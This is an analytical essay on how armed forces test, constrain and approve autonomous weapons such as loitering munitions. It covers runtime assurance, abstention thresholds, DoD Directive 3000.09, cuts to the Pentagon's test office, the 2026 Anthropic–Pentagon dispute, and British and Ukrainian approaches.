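In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, who was US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, writes that American forces have restricted their autonomous weapons in two ways. Designers program the weapon to attack only listed classes of target, and users limit the area and duration of its search. The CAPTOR mine, which entered service in 1979, was anchored in deep water, ignored surface ships and released a torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. There were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines would have known where the mines were,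 so it had very little to attack by mistake.

The loitering munition has a closer American predecessor, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS). Engineers developed it after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) and destroy anything that matched its library of targets. LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially if the search covered a larger area or lasted longer. A radio link would have let an operator intervene, but it would have raised the cost and given the enemy something new to attack.

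American forces fielded the CBU-105, a bomb that releases 40 small submunitions over a group of vehicles that a person has chosen. Each submunition picks its own vehicle, but does so within seconds and, ideally, inside an area of 1,500 by 500 feet. The loitering munition searches for an hour over a 10 km square, which is about 1,400 times as large.

An envelope for the munition might allow attacks on listed types of tank, in open country, by day, inside the square, for one hour, with no more than five civilian vehicles present. Software can enforce the area and the one-hour limit, but it can enforce the list of tanks only as well as its classifier recognises them. The munition's camera cannot watch all 100 square kilometres at once, so the limit on civilian vehicles depends on what the commander knows.

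### The commander's check

Work would require anyone who authorises an attack to have enough information about the weapon, the target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present. A commander can meet this requirement at launch and be wrong half an hour later. Suppose that groups of civilian vehicles enter the square at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance that at least one group enters within *t* hours of the last reconnaissance is:

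1 − e^(−*t*/10)

If the last reconnaissance took place 20 minutes before activation and the search lasts an hour, the chance is about 12 per cent. Cutting the search to ten minutes reduces it to 5 per cent, and also repeating the reconnaissance just before activation reduces it to less than 2 per cent.

Real arrivals, however, come in clusters, because people flee when shelling starts or the front line moves. Commanders are also likely to launch munitions at those times, so a rate based on quiet weeks would be too low then.

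The commander also has to interpret the conditions for which the weapon was approved. If testers approved the munition for "open country" after flights over desert, the commander must decide whether a plain with scattered orchards is similar enough. That decision requires knowledge of both the plain and the tests, and a commander whose troops are under attack has a strong reason to conclude that the plain qualifies.

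### Runtime assurance

To enforce limits in flight, engineers use runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified component can override a complex, unverified one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement. A primary controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, proposes each action. A monitor checks whether the action would lead to a breach of a safety limit, and if so, a backup controller replaces or changes the action.

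The monitor has to act early enough for the backup to work. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time. The munition has a similar problem at the edge of its square. If it flies at 30 metres per second and banks at 30 degrees, the radius of its turn in still air is:

*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan 30°) = 30² / (9.8 × 0.577) ≈ 160 metres

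A munition flying straight at the boundary must therefore start turning at least 160 metres before it, plus a margin for wind and navigation errors. Engineers can prove that a monitor following this rule will keep the munition inside the square, provided the monitor receives accurate positions and the munition turns as the model predicts.

Such a proof remains valid after developers retrain the munition's neural network, because it holds for any output from the network. Testers would have to restart their count of vehicle-recognition trials after retraining, but they would not have to verify the boundary again. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance should increase confidence in a system's safety, but that developers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

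The method has worked in flight tests. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes September 2024 flights of a modified F-16 fighter fitted with a system called Guardrails. The system blends the pilot's commands with a safe manoeuvre and gives the manoeuvre more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. The pilots tried to fly through an altitude floor, an altitude ceiling and a virtual fence, and Guardrails stopped them each time.

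Guardrails passed all 14 tests, although the acceleration briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a *g* because the aircraft's controls behaved in a more complicated way than modelled. Fourteen successes alone would show only that the failure rate is unlikely to exceed about 19 per cent. Most of the confidence in Guardrails therefore has to come from the mathematics, which depends on the accuracy of the model.

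### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Air forces already rely on runtime assurance to stop pilots from flying undamaged fighters into the ground. Such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths (Weber 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*). The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 *g*.

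In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 *g*. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him three times over the radio to recover. Around the time of the third call, Auto GCAS took over and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, published by one of the system's developers, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft over a period that began at about the same time. Experts can disagree about what counts as a save. The EurAsian Times reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits the F-22's version with three saves, while Lockheed Martin accepts only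 one. A count of saves also leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent, so it is not a success rate. AFRL does state that the system can prevent 98 per cent of ground collisions on F-16s.

Even the lowest count is strong evidence for runtime assurance, because software saved people's lives by acting at the last moment, when they could not.

The system succeeded partly because its designers limited when it could act. Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system must not act during landing or refuelling, or if a subsystem it depends on has failed. To find out when it should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began with less than 1.5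 seconds to spare. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

Users would likewise press for looser limits on a weapon's monitor, because a munition that aborts whenever it detects a farm vehicle will destroy few tanks. But commanders who loosen those limits endanger other people, whereas switching off Auto GCAS mainly endangers the pilot.

The two monitors also differ in what they have to measure. Auto GCAS measures the distance to the ground, which is not disguised and stays where the map shows it. No instrument measures whether an attack is unlawful. A munition's monitor can check related quantities, such as the distance to a mapped hospital or the number of people in view, but an attack may pass every check and still be unlawful. The tank beside the bridge, for example, looked the same an hour later, when attacking it might no longer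 have been lawful.

An enemy can also interfere with the measurements a munition does make. False satellite signals could lead it out of its square while the monitor calculated that it was still inside.

The safe responses are more alike. A fighter about to hit the ground should pull up, and a munition should usually break off when there is doubt, but both must do so in time. A munition that dives at 50 metres per second and needs three seconds to pull out cannot break off in time if a person steps out from behind the tank during the last 150 metres.

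### Unfamiliar objects and abstention

An envelope should also exclude kinds of objects that testers never showed the munition. To catch distribution shift as it happens, designers can add a detector that estimates how far each image differs from the training data. If the difference is too great, the munition abstains and does not attack.

Designers have to choose how sensitive to make such a detector, and current ones perform poorly at strict settings. *ICONIC-444* (2026) introduces a set of 3.1 million images for testing them. When the researchers set a detector to accept 95 per cent of familiar objects, it also accepted 31.6 per cent of glass shards, which were unfamiliar, because it confused them with almond shells. Existing methods did even worse when they had to accept 99 per cent of familiar objects. More complex models did not necessarily do better, and a detector with an overall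 score above 90 per cent could still miss many unfamiliar objects at the setting a user needed.

That figure is for glass shards, so it doesn't apply directly to a weapon, but it gives a sense of scale. With the same miss rate, a munition that met 40 unfamiliar vehicles would treat about 13 of them as familiar, and its detector would also reject one familiar tank in 20. The munition's classifier would then determine whether it attacked any of the 13.

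*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for software that locates objects in pictures, distinguishes between unknown objects that the software overlooks and those it mistakes for something known. If the munition mistakes an unusual tractor for a tank, it may attack the tractor. If it overlooks the tractor, it will not aim at the tractor, but it may attack a tank next to it without counting the tractor's driver as a bystander.

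Designers can also make the munition abstain when its classifier is unsure. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that a wrongful attack is *k* times as bad as letting a tank escape, and that the classifier's confidence *p* is accurate. Attacking is worthwhile only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

*p* > *k*(1 − *p*), so *p* > *k*/(*k* + 1)

The munition's threshold of 90 per cent is therefore right only if a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as an escaped tank. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold should be 99 per cent. Somebody has to choose this ratio, *k*. The calculation fails on unfamiliar images because the classifier's confidence is unreliable for them.

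### Advance control directives

A commander can also write down in advance what a weapon may do when nobody can communicate with it. The philosopher and cognitive scientist S. Kate Devitt (2023) calls this an advance control directive in *Meaningful Human Command*. It is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

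The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and operational experts by working through simulated missions, slowed down or sped up so that people could follow each decision. The directive would describe the weapon, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and tolerance of risk, and who is responsible for what. Afterwards the weapon would produce a record of what it had done. Devitt argues that any justified use of autonomous weapons should have such a directive, but does not endorse any particular use.

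Devitt also reports much evidence that advance care directives have failed to improve the outcomes that matter. A dying patient's condition changes quickly, and few conversations beforehand go deep enough to cover what happens. Devitt warns military planners to take this failure seriously, but suggests that they may do better because they can restrict a machine to a few functions they can plan for.

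The munition is also at a disadvantage because, once it is out of contact, nobody is there to interpret the commander's directive. A care directive, by contrast, guides a relative or doctor who can see the patient and think about what the patient would have wanted.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose turning instructions of this kind into clauses that a chip inside the machine checks before each action. While a military system is out of contact, its authority would lapse at preset limits of area, time and target class. They compare this to investors who set in advance the prices at which they will buy and sell shares. The resulting trades are still the investors' own decisions.

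That comparison works because the price is most of what an investor needs to know, and the market supplies it at the moment of the trade. A commander has no such single figure for an attack. Blycha and colleagues accept that the clauses do not constrain anything their drafters left out, and their proposal is a design without test results. It does contain a useful rule for abstention, under which a component that has learned from examples may narrow the machine's authority but never widen it. An unfamiliarity detector could then stop an attack that the other checks allowed, but could not permit one that they forbade.

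### A refugee convoy enters the square

Suppose a reconnaissance drone photographs the square at 9.40 and finds six tanks and three civilian vehicles. The envelope permits five civilian vehicles, so the commander activates the munition at 10.00 and soon loses contact with it. At 10.20 a convoy of 40 vehicles enters from the east, carrying families from a town under shelling. It consists of cars, two buses and tractors pulling covered trailers. A retreating enemy tank is driving among them.

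The vehicles travel at 30 km/h, 50 metres apart, so the convoy has left the square by about 10.44. Photographs of the square taken at 9.40 and 11.00 would not show the convoy.

| Who or what | What they could detect | Result without a radio link |
|---|---|---|
| Timer and boundary monitor | No breach, because the munition is within its hour and its square | The search continues |
| Target classifier | Most of the cars and buses are not tanks, but one vehicle is | The munition may attack the tank, or a tractor it mistakes for one |
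| Unfamiliarity detector | Perhaps an odd-looking trailer | Little changes, because cars and buses are familiar |
| Vehicle counter | Too many vehicles in one camera view | The munition aborts if the count passes five |
| Nearby troops, another drone or an aid agency | The convoy and who is in it | They can tell the commander, who cannot tell the munition |
| People in the convoy | Who they are | They have no way to tell the munition |

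The unfamiliarity detector is little use here. It examines one vehicle at a time, and each vehicle is ordinary, so it will miss that the situation has changed.

A vehicle counter is the most promising onboard check, since its rule is simple and engineers can test it. But if the camera shows 200 metres of road, vehicles 50 metres apart will appear at most five at a time, and the munition will not abort. Designers could fix this by adding up the vehicles over several minutes, if they had thought of a spread-out convoy. They would then need another rule for families on foot. An enemy who learned the counting rule could protect tanks by driving them close together with a few lorries.

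A person watching the same pictures might recognise the convoy from the mattresses on the car roofs, even with only five vehicles in view. But the drone crew in Uruzgan watched a much smaller convoy for hours and mistook its passengers for fighters.

### The decision to launch

Robert Work openly places human judgment at the start of the attack. His principles allow a weapon to select and attack targets without further oversight if it stays within authorised limits and its actions follow from a person's deliberate decision to carry out a lawful attack. He objects to supervising every submunition because a single CBU-105 would require 40 operators, each watching for a few seconds.

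That objection is convincing for a weapon that finishes in seconds, because almost nothing can change between the decision and the strike. It is also fairly convincing for CAPTOR, which could wait for months in a place where civilians did not go. In the loitering munition's square, a commander at 10.00 can judge only from the latest reports and what is likely to happen next. By 10.30 the forecast is wrong, and nobody is judging whether to attack the tank among the buses. The envelope has moved only part of the judgment to the launch. Its designers can reduce the part that is left out by choosing empty areas and short searches, but the weapon is then useful in fewer places.

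With a working radio link, a commander who heard about the convoy at 10.22 could call off the munition, or the munition could send a picture of the tank and request a decision. Without the link, the commander is worse off than the flight instructor over Arizona, who could at least call the pilot. Blycha and colleagues' design also depends on the link, because an order withdrawing a machine's authority takes effect only when the machine receives it. The US rule on engagements that overrun their intended time or area would not help, because the convoy arrives within both.

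Designers could instead make the munition stop searching when it loses contact, or require fresh permission every five minutes. Under the second rule, a commander who learned of the convoy could end the search within five minutes by not renewing permission. But the enemy could also end the search by jamming the radio. Armed forces want autonomous munitions largely because they can keep working when jamming cuts such links, so either rule would remove much of the reason for buying them.

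## How armed forces decide that testing is enough

Officials have to decide how much testing a weapon needs before troops may use it, and they can't settle that from test results alone. If testers show that a loitering munition wrongly attacks fewer than one vehicle in 100, somebody still has to decide whether that rate is low enough. In the United States, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, sets out who decides and what they must check.

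### Testing and judgment in the American directive

The directive requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". It lists testing, training and doctrine as measures that support this requirement. A weapon that passed every test but left commanders unable to judge its use would not comply. American policy therefore requires both testing and human judgment.

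The directive does not define "appropriate" or specify when a person must exercise that judgment. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on where the weapon operates. A commander who studies the 10 km square and then launches the munition might satisfy the requirement even if nobody judges any of the attacks that follow.

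The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop, and it sets out how officials may approve weapons that attack without an operator's involvement. Officials sometimes describe it as stricter than this. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a department official who said in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop".

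### Two approvals

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The table summarises their main checks.

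| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls and the training allow it |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests in realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests assess performance in those conditions |
| People and objects that are not targets | The design and planned use account for the risk to them | No separate check, but testing must reflect the possible consequences of an unintended engagement |
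| Later changes | No separate check | Engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, and someone monitors changes in its surroundings and use |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

Before a weapon is fielded, the officials verify that testing "assesses" its performance. The directive does not set a result that the weapon must achieve, so the officials decide how well it has to do. They would presumably reject a weapon that did badly.

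Under the directive, releasing any system for operational use, even a prototype, counts as fielding, so a fast purchasing route does not avoid the second approval. Laboratory research and field experiments need neither approval. Breaking Defense noted in 2023 that even the most advanced American autonomous weapon programmes were still at that stage.

### Weapons that avoid senior review

Some weapons do not need these approvals, although they still need testing. One exemption covers weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects while an operator supervises and can intervene. It exists because such attacks may come too fast, or in numbers too large, for people to handle one by one. Defensive weapons can still be dangerous. The Patriot air-defence system would probably qualify for the exemption, and Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

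Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, and whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends partly on how its users intend to employ it. Just Security gives the example of Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril. The drones can reportedly recognise and track targets themselves, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. A change in operating procedure, with little or no change to the hardware, might therefore turn an exempt weapon into one that needs two approvals. The directive makes commanders responsible for not making such a change without permission.

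In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review's approvals and the checks that accompany them. The directive's separate requirement for rigorous testing still applies, but under a waiver senior officials do not have to check whether the testing was good enough.

The defence act for fiscal year 2026 introduced a requirement to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the notice to describe the weapon, explain the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. Although 30 days is quick for a congressional report, a force could launch a munition 100 times a day, so 3,000 flights might take place before the committees hear of the waiver.

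### "Sufficient confidence" and "acceptable levels"

The 2012 directive stated that testing and training would "ensure" that autonomous weapons work as anticipated in realistic conditions. The equivalent passage in the 2023 version states that these measures will "provide sufficient confidence" that they do, although the section on testing still uses "ensure". Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the revision, told Breaking Defense that it was "not a major policy change". Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive inadequate, agreed that the revision did not radically alter the policy.

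The new wording is more accurate, because testing cannot ensure that a weapon will never attack the wrong object. But the directive doesn't specify an acceptable error rate or a level of confidence, so one official might accept 59 trials without an error while another might require 3,000.

The directive requires designers only to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It does not require the lowest possible risk, which is reasonable because a weapon could achieve that only by never attacking. The standard also allows the acceptable error rate to rise with the importance of the mission. An official might accept one wrongful attack in 20 to stop an armoured column from reaching a city, but reject that rate on a routine patrol.

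The definition of an unintended engagement has a similar gap. It includes collateral damage only when it is "unacceptable", meaning beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intentions allow, so harm to bystanders within those limits does not count as a failure. Two offices could therefore agree on what happened in each of the same 1,000 attacks and still report different numbers of failures.

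The directive anticipates more precise standards. It has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The same official oversees concrete, testable requirements for all the weapon's "non-AI elements", such as the munition's timer. For AI elements such as the target classifier, officials have the harder task of turning the department's ethical principles into testable requirements, a problem that DARPA's ASIMOV programme set out to investigate.

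### Which weapons officials have reviewed

The public cannot tell how demanding the reviews are, because the Pentagon does not discuss them. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon. Just Security wrote in July 2026 that there had been no reports of the United States authorising a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but no official denial either.

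Congress receives more information, because a law from the previous year requires reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act requires those reports to cover legal reviews too. Outsiders still do not know how many weapons officials have approved, rejected or sent back for more testing. Rejections would be especially informative. The LOCAAS case shows that officials can refuse a munition that has passed its tests, but work on LOCAAS began long before the directive existed.

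Armed forces have good reason to keep a weapon's approved conditions and known weaknesses secret, since an enemy could use them. An independent inspector with access to the secret files could check the approval process without publishing them. The Pentagon's test office has been the closest thing to such an inspector.

### Retesting after software updates

The directive requires testing before fielding to show that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Further changes after initial operational testing must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that they have not weakened critical safety features.

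How much testing a change needs depends partly on the weapon's operating states. The loitering munition might have five, called transit, search, track, dive and abort. A state transition matrix records which states can follow which:

| From | States that may follow |
|---|---|
| Transit | Search, abort |
| Search | Track, abort |
| Track | Search, dive, abort |
| Dive | Abort |
| Abort | None |

If engineers let the munition return from abort to search, they change the matrix. Under the directive, such a change may require another operational test of the whole system, and each new or revised state requires appropriate additional testing. These rules work well for conventional software, where a dangerous change often appears as a new path through the program.

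Retraining a target classifier may leave the matrix unchanged. The munition still goes from search to track to dive, but it now dives on different vehicles. The directive's general rule still requires appropriate testing of this change, and a new senior review is necessary if the algorithms differ so much that the original approval no longer covers them. Somebody has to judge whether they differ that much, and engineers can't tell from the number of changed weights whether the munition now classifies tractors as tanks.

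The workload grows quickly if testers treat each new version as a new weapon. A force that retrained its munitions every two weeks, and each time repeated the 3,000 trials needed for a 0.1 per cent limit, would run 78,000 trials a year. Automated tests on recorded images make that feasible, and the directive encourages automation. But a force will often retrain its munitions because the enemy has adopted a new kind of camouflage, and the force will have few recordings of that camouflage to test on.

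In a separate review of weapons testing, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that the Pentagon's policies require repeated rounds of testing, continuing advice from users, and digital twins, which are computer models updated to match a real system. The Pentagon agreed at least partly with 12 of GAO's 13 recommendations. Repeated testing suits software better than one large test before fielding, but it makes certification less of a single decision, because officials would have to keep renewing their judgment for as long as the weapon was in service.

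### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though it could have issued one privately. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version.

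The memorandum also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to send two White House officials standard methods for testing AI used in national security for review. The methods were to be submitted at suitable levels of classification and published only "where appropriate". The agencies could have met the deadline without publishing anything, and it is unclear whether they met it.

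Under the memorandum, agencies should remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and also test rigorously. They must adopt only AI that is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Two of these terms could make the rules for an autonomous munition stricter. One is robustness, which the memorandum defines to include maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions, while an operating envelope covers only performance within them.

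Controllability means being able to monitor a system and correct it as needed. Nobody can do either for a munition that has lost radio contact. The Pentagon could argue that an onboard monitor meets the definition, but a monitor can correct only the problems its designers anticipated. If the word has its ordinary meaning in the new directive, it becomes harder to approve letting the munition operate unsupervised for an hour.

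Some senators fear that the update will weaken safeguards instead. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that the department might change policy faster than it could think through the consequences. Mike Rounds, a Republican, worried any policy would be out of date within six months. Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, was less concerned because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. But he thought Congress should write the human role in decisions about force into law.

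In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), would make the existing review process a legal requirement and explain what human judgment involves. Weapons would have to allow supervision, include ways for people to intervene or end an engagement, and keep records of how they selected targets. The draft also encourages the Pentagon to use autonomous weapons, so it is presumably not meant to ban them, but the rule on intervention would be difficult to reconcile with a munition that operators cannot communicate with.

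The draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Aviation regulators have relied on such records for decades. For weapons, the near misses may be the most useful entries, because an attack that somebody stops in time otherwise leaves little trace. In October the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include safeguards of this kind in the final defence act, which had not passed by early December.

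### A smaller test office

Much of the directive depends on the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, which sets standards for realistic testing, approves test plans for the programmes it oversees, and decides when a change calls for more tests. Congress created the office in 1983 after failures that included an unsuccessful anti-aircraft gun and rifles that had malfunctioned in combat, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*.

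In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. He argued that the office did redundant work that the law did not require, and that it slowed the delivery of good weapons to troops, according to *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and the budget fell by almost 80 per cent, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) that cites GAO. The office also lost senior civilians whose rank had helped them deal with the heads of weapon programmes as near equals.

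GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. GAO warned that troops might receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls" (quoted in Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026).

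An undocumented shortfall is especially dangerous in an autonomous weapon. A commander who doesn't know that the munition performs badly in haze will launch it instead of waiting for clear air, and will have followed the rules in doing so. An operating envelope depends on someone having found the weapon's limits and written them down.

The gap is widest for programmes that use a faster purchasing route called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 the test office oversaw only 15 of about 110 such programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The law does not explicitly require it to oversee the others. The directive requires testing even when the office is not involved, and the armed services have their own test organisations. But without the office's oversight, a service that wants a weapon quickly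 may be the only one to judge whether its testing was rigorous.

The public has lost access too. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the office had removed all its public reports from its website. Outsiders could calculate how little the StormBreaker bomb's early tests proved about its failure rate only because the office had published how many succeeded and failed. Without such figures, they have to accept an official's assurance that testing was sufficient.

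The Senate committee's draft would give the same office the job of checking that autonomous weapons work against adversaries who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request for that year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

### Faster buying and a new command

Hegseth has also tried to speed up the purchase of drones and of weapons that shoot them down. In autumn 2026 he issued guidance to shorten the approval process for counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Many of these weapons defend bases under an operator's supervision, so they would not need the directive's senior review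 in any case, and ordinary testing is the main protection against mistakes.

A larger change is the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin limited operations. According to the memo, its mission is to help the armed forces and industry rapidly build cheap unmanned systems and adapt them. Creating the command requires legislation, but the memo says the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

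A single robotics command could help with testing by collecting data from all the services, so that the Army learned about a fault the Navy had found. But it could also have conflicting roles. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, a Senate bill would make the commander of a proposed robotics command the main authority for operational tests of robotic and autonomous systems. The person responsible for getting these weapons to troops would then also judge whether they were ready. Aviation has faced a similar conflict of interest because company engineers are allowed to check compliance, but an outside regulator still issues the certificate.

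### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon publicly disputed who decides whether an AI system is good enough. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept such restrictions from a supplier.

In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove important for national defence, but argued that current frontier models were not reliable enough to run them. He offered to help the Pentagon improve their reliability. He also argued that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be trusted to exercise the judgment that trained troops do.

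More testing could answer the argument about reliability. Models have improved considerably since February, and a developer might one day show that a particular model makes few enough mistakes at a particular task. Greater general ability would not be enough evidence of this, because a model that can prove theorems can still confuse an ambulance with a troop carrier. The argument about judgment is harder to answer with test results because it concerns situations nobody thought to test.

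The Pentagon argued that the law and its own policies already govern the use of weapons, and that a company should not have a veto over lawful operations. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one, accepting that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation.

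Anthropic knew more than the Pentagon about how its model fails, but less about the missions. When an aircraft manufacturer and an airline disagree about whether an aircraft is safe, a regulator independent of both can decide. No such regulator existed here, so the two sides tried to settle the dispute through contracts and then litigation.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February and published some of the terms. These bar the department from using OpenAI's system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. They also cite the 2023 directive as requiring rigorous verification, validation and testing before the department deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons.

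The first of these terms may exclude less than it seems to, because the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person to control each attack. The strength of the term on testing depends on the testing itself, for which the directive sets no pass mark. OpenAI stated that the agreement preserves the standards in force when the parties signed it, even if policy changes later. That would give some protection if the directive were weakened, but it would not replace the test staff who are supposed to apply the standards.

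OpenAI also agreed to supply its models only through the cloud. A munition that had lost contact could not use a cloud model, so this restriction may rule out the loitering munition more firmly than the contract's wording does. The restriction would not stop a cloud model from suggesting targets to connected weapons or people.

The directive covers weapon systems, and Just Security finds it unclear how the directive's categories apply to AI that plans attacks for people to carry out. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Such use came under scrutiny after American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school. The school was labelled as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data, and testing the weapon that hit it would not have corrected the label.

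### British rules and Ukrainian practice

Britain bases its rules on the risks of AI rather than on a category of weapon. The Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It applies to AI throughout British defence, including software that only advises people. Project teams must assess ethical and technical risks, and riskier projects need more senior approval. Designated senior officers are responsible for their organisations' compliance.

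British policy also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Much like the American wording, the phrase does not define how much is enough. A British official would have to decide whether launching the munition into a nearly empty square is enough involvement, and whether it would still be enough if the square contained a main road. The main advantage of the British policy is that it covers the targeting software that may fall outside the American directive, but the directive gives officials a more specific list of things to check before they approve a weapon.

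Ukraine has had to decide much faster. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, its government shortened the process for approving drones, and in 2023 it set up Brave1, a platform that connects developers with the armed forces. Units try new equipment at the front and report problems to the makers, who can send back a revised version within weeks. Under a points scheme, units upload videos of their strikes, earn points for confirmed hits, and exchange the points for more equipment.

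This arrangement corrects one of the main weaknesses of testing before fielding, because units at the front face the enemy every day as it adapts. If Russian jamming defeats a drone, its makers soon hear about it and buyers lose interest.

Points for confirmed hits measure whether a drone destroys enemy equipment, but not how often it attacks something else. Units earn the points by uploading video of their hits, so they have little reason to upload a strike on a tractor. If the drone's camera feed ends on impact, nobody may discover that the vehicle was civilian. Confirmed hits also provide little evidence of how well a drone selects targets unsupervised, since a person has usually chosen the target.

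A country defending its own territory also has more reason to approve weapons quickly. Ukrainian civilians suffer if drones make mistakes near the front, but they also suffer if Russian forces break through. A government in that position can reasonably accept a risk that a country at peace should not.

### What waiting costs

People who want faster approval have a strong argument. If a weapon would save lives, more people die each month that further testing delays it, and those deaths do not appear in any test report. Soldiers may have to attack tanks at close range with older weapons while officials wait for more test results. An enemy that fields new weapons sooner may win battles it would otherwise have lost.

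The value of waiting depends on how likely it is that the tests will find something. In the earlier example of the dust-haze fault, testers needed 149 separate days, or about five months, for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Suppose that the munition would save ten soldiers a month, so the delay costs 50 lives. If the fault exists, the first day of haze in service will produce 100 wrongful attacks. Suppose that each kills four people, 400 in all, before the force withdraws the munition. If *q* is the probability that the munition has such a fault, testing saves more lives than it costs when:

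0.95 × 400 × *q* > 50, so *q* > 0.13

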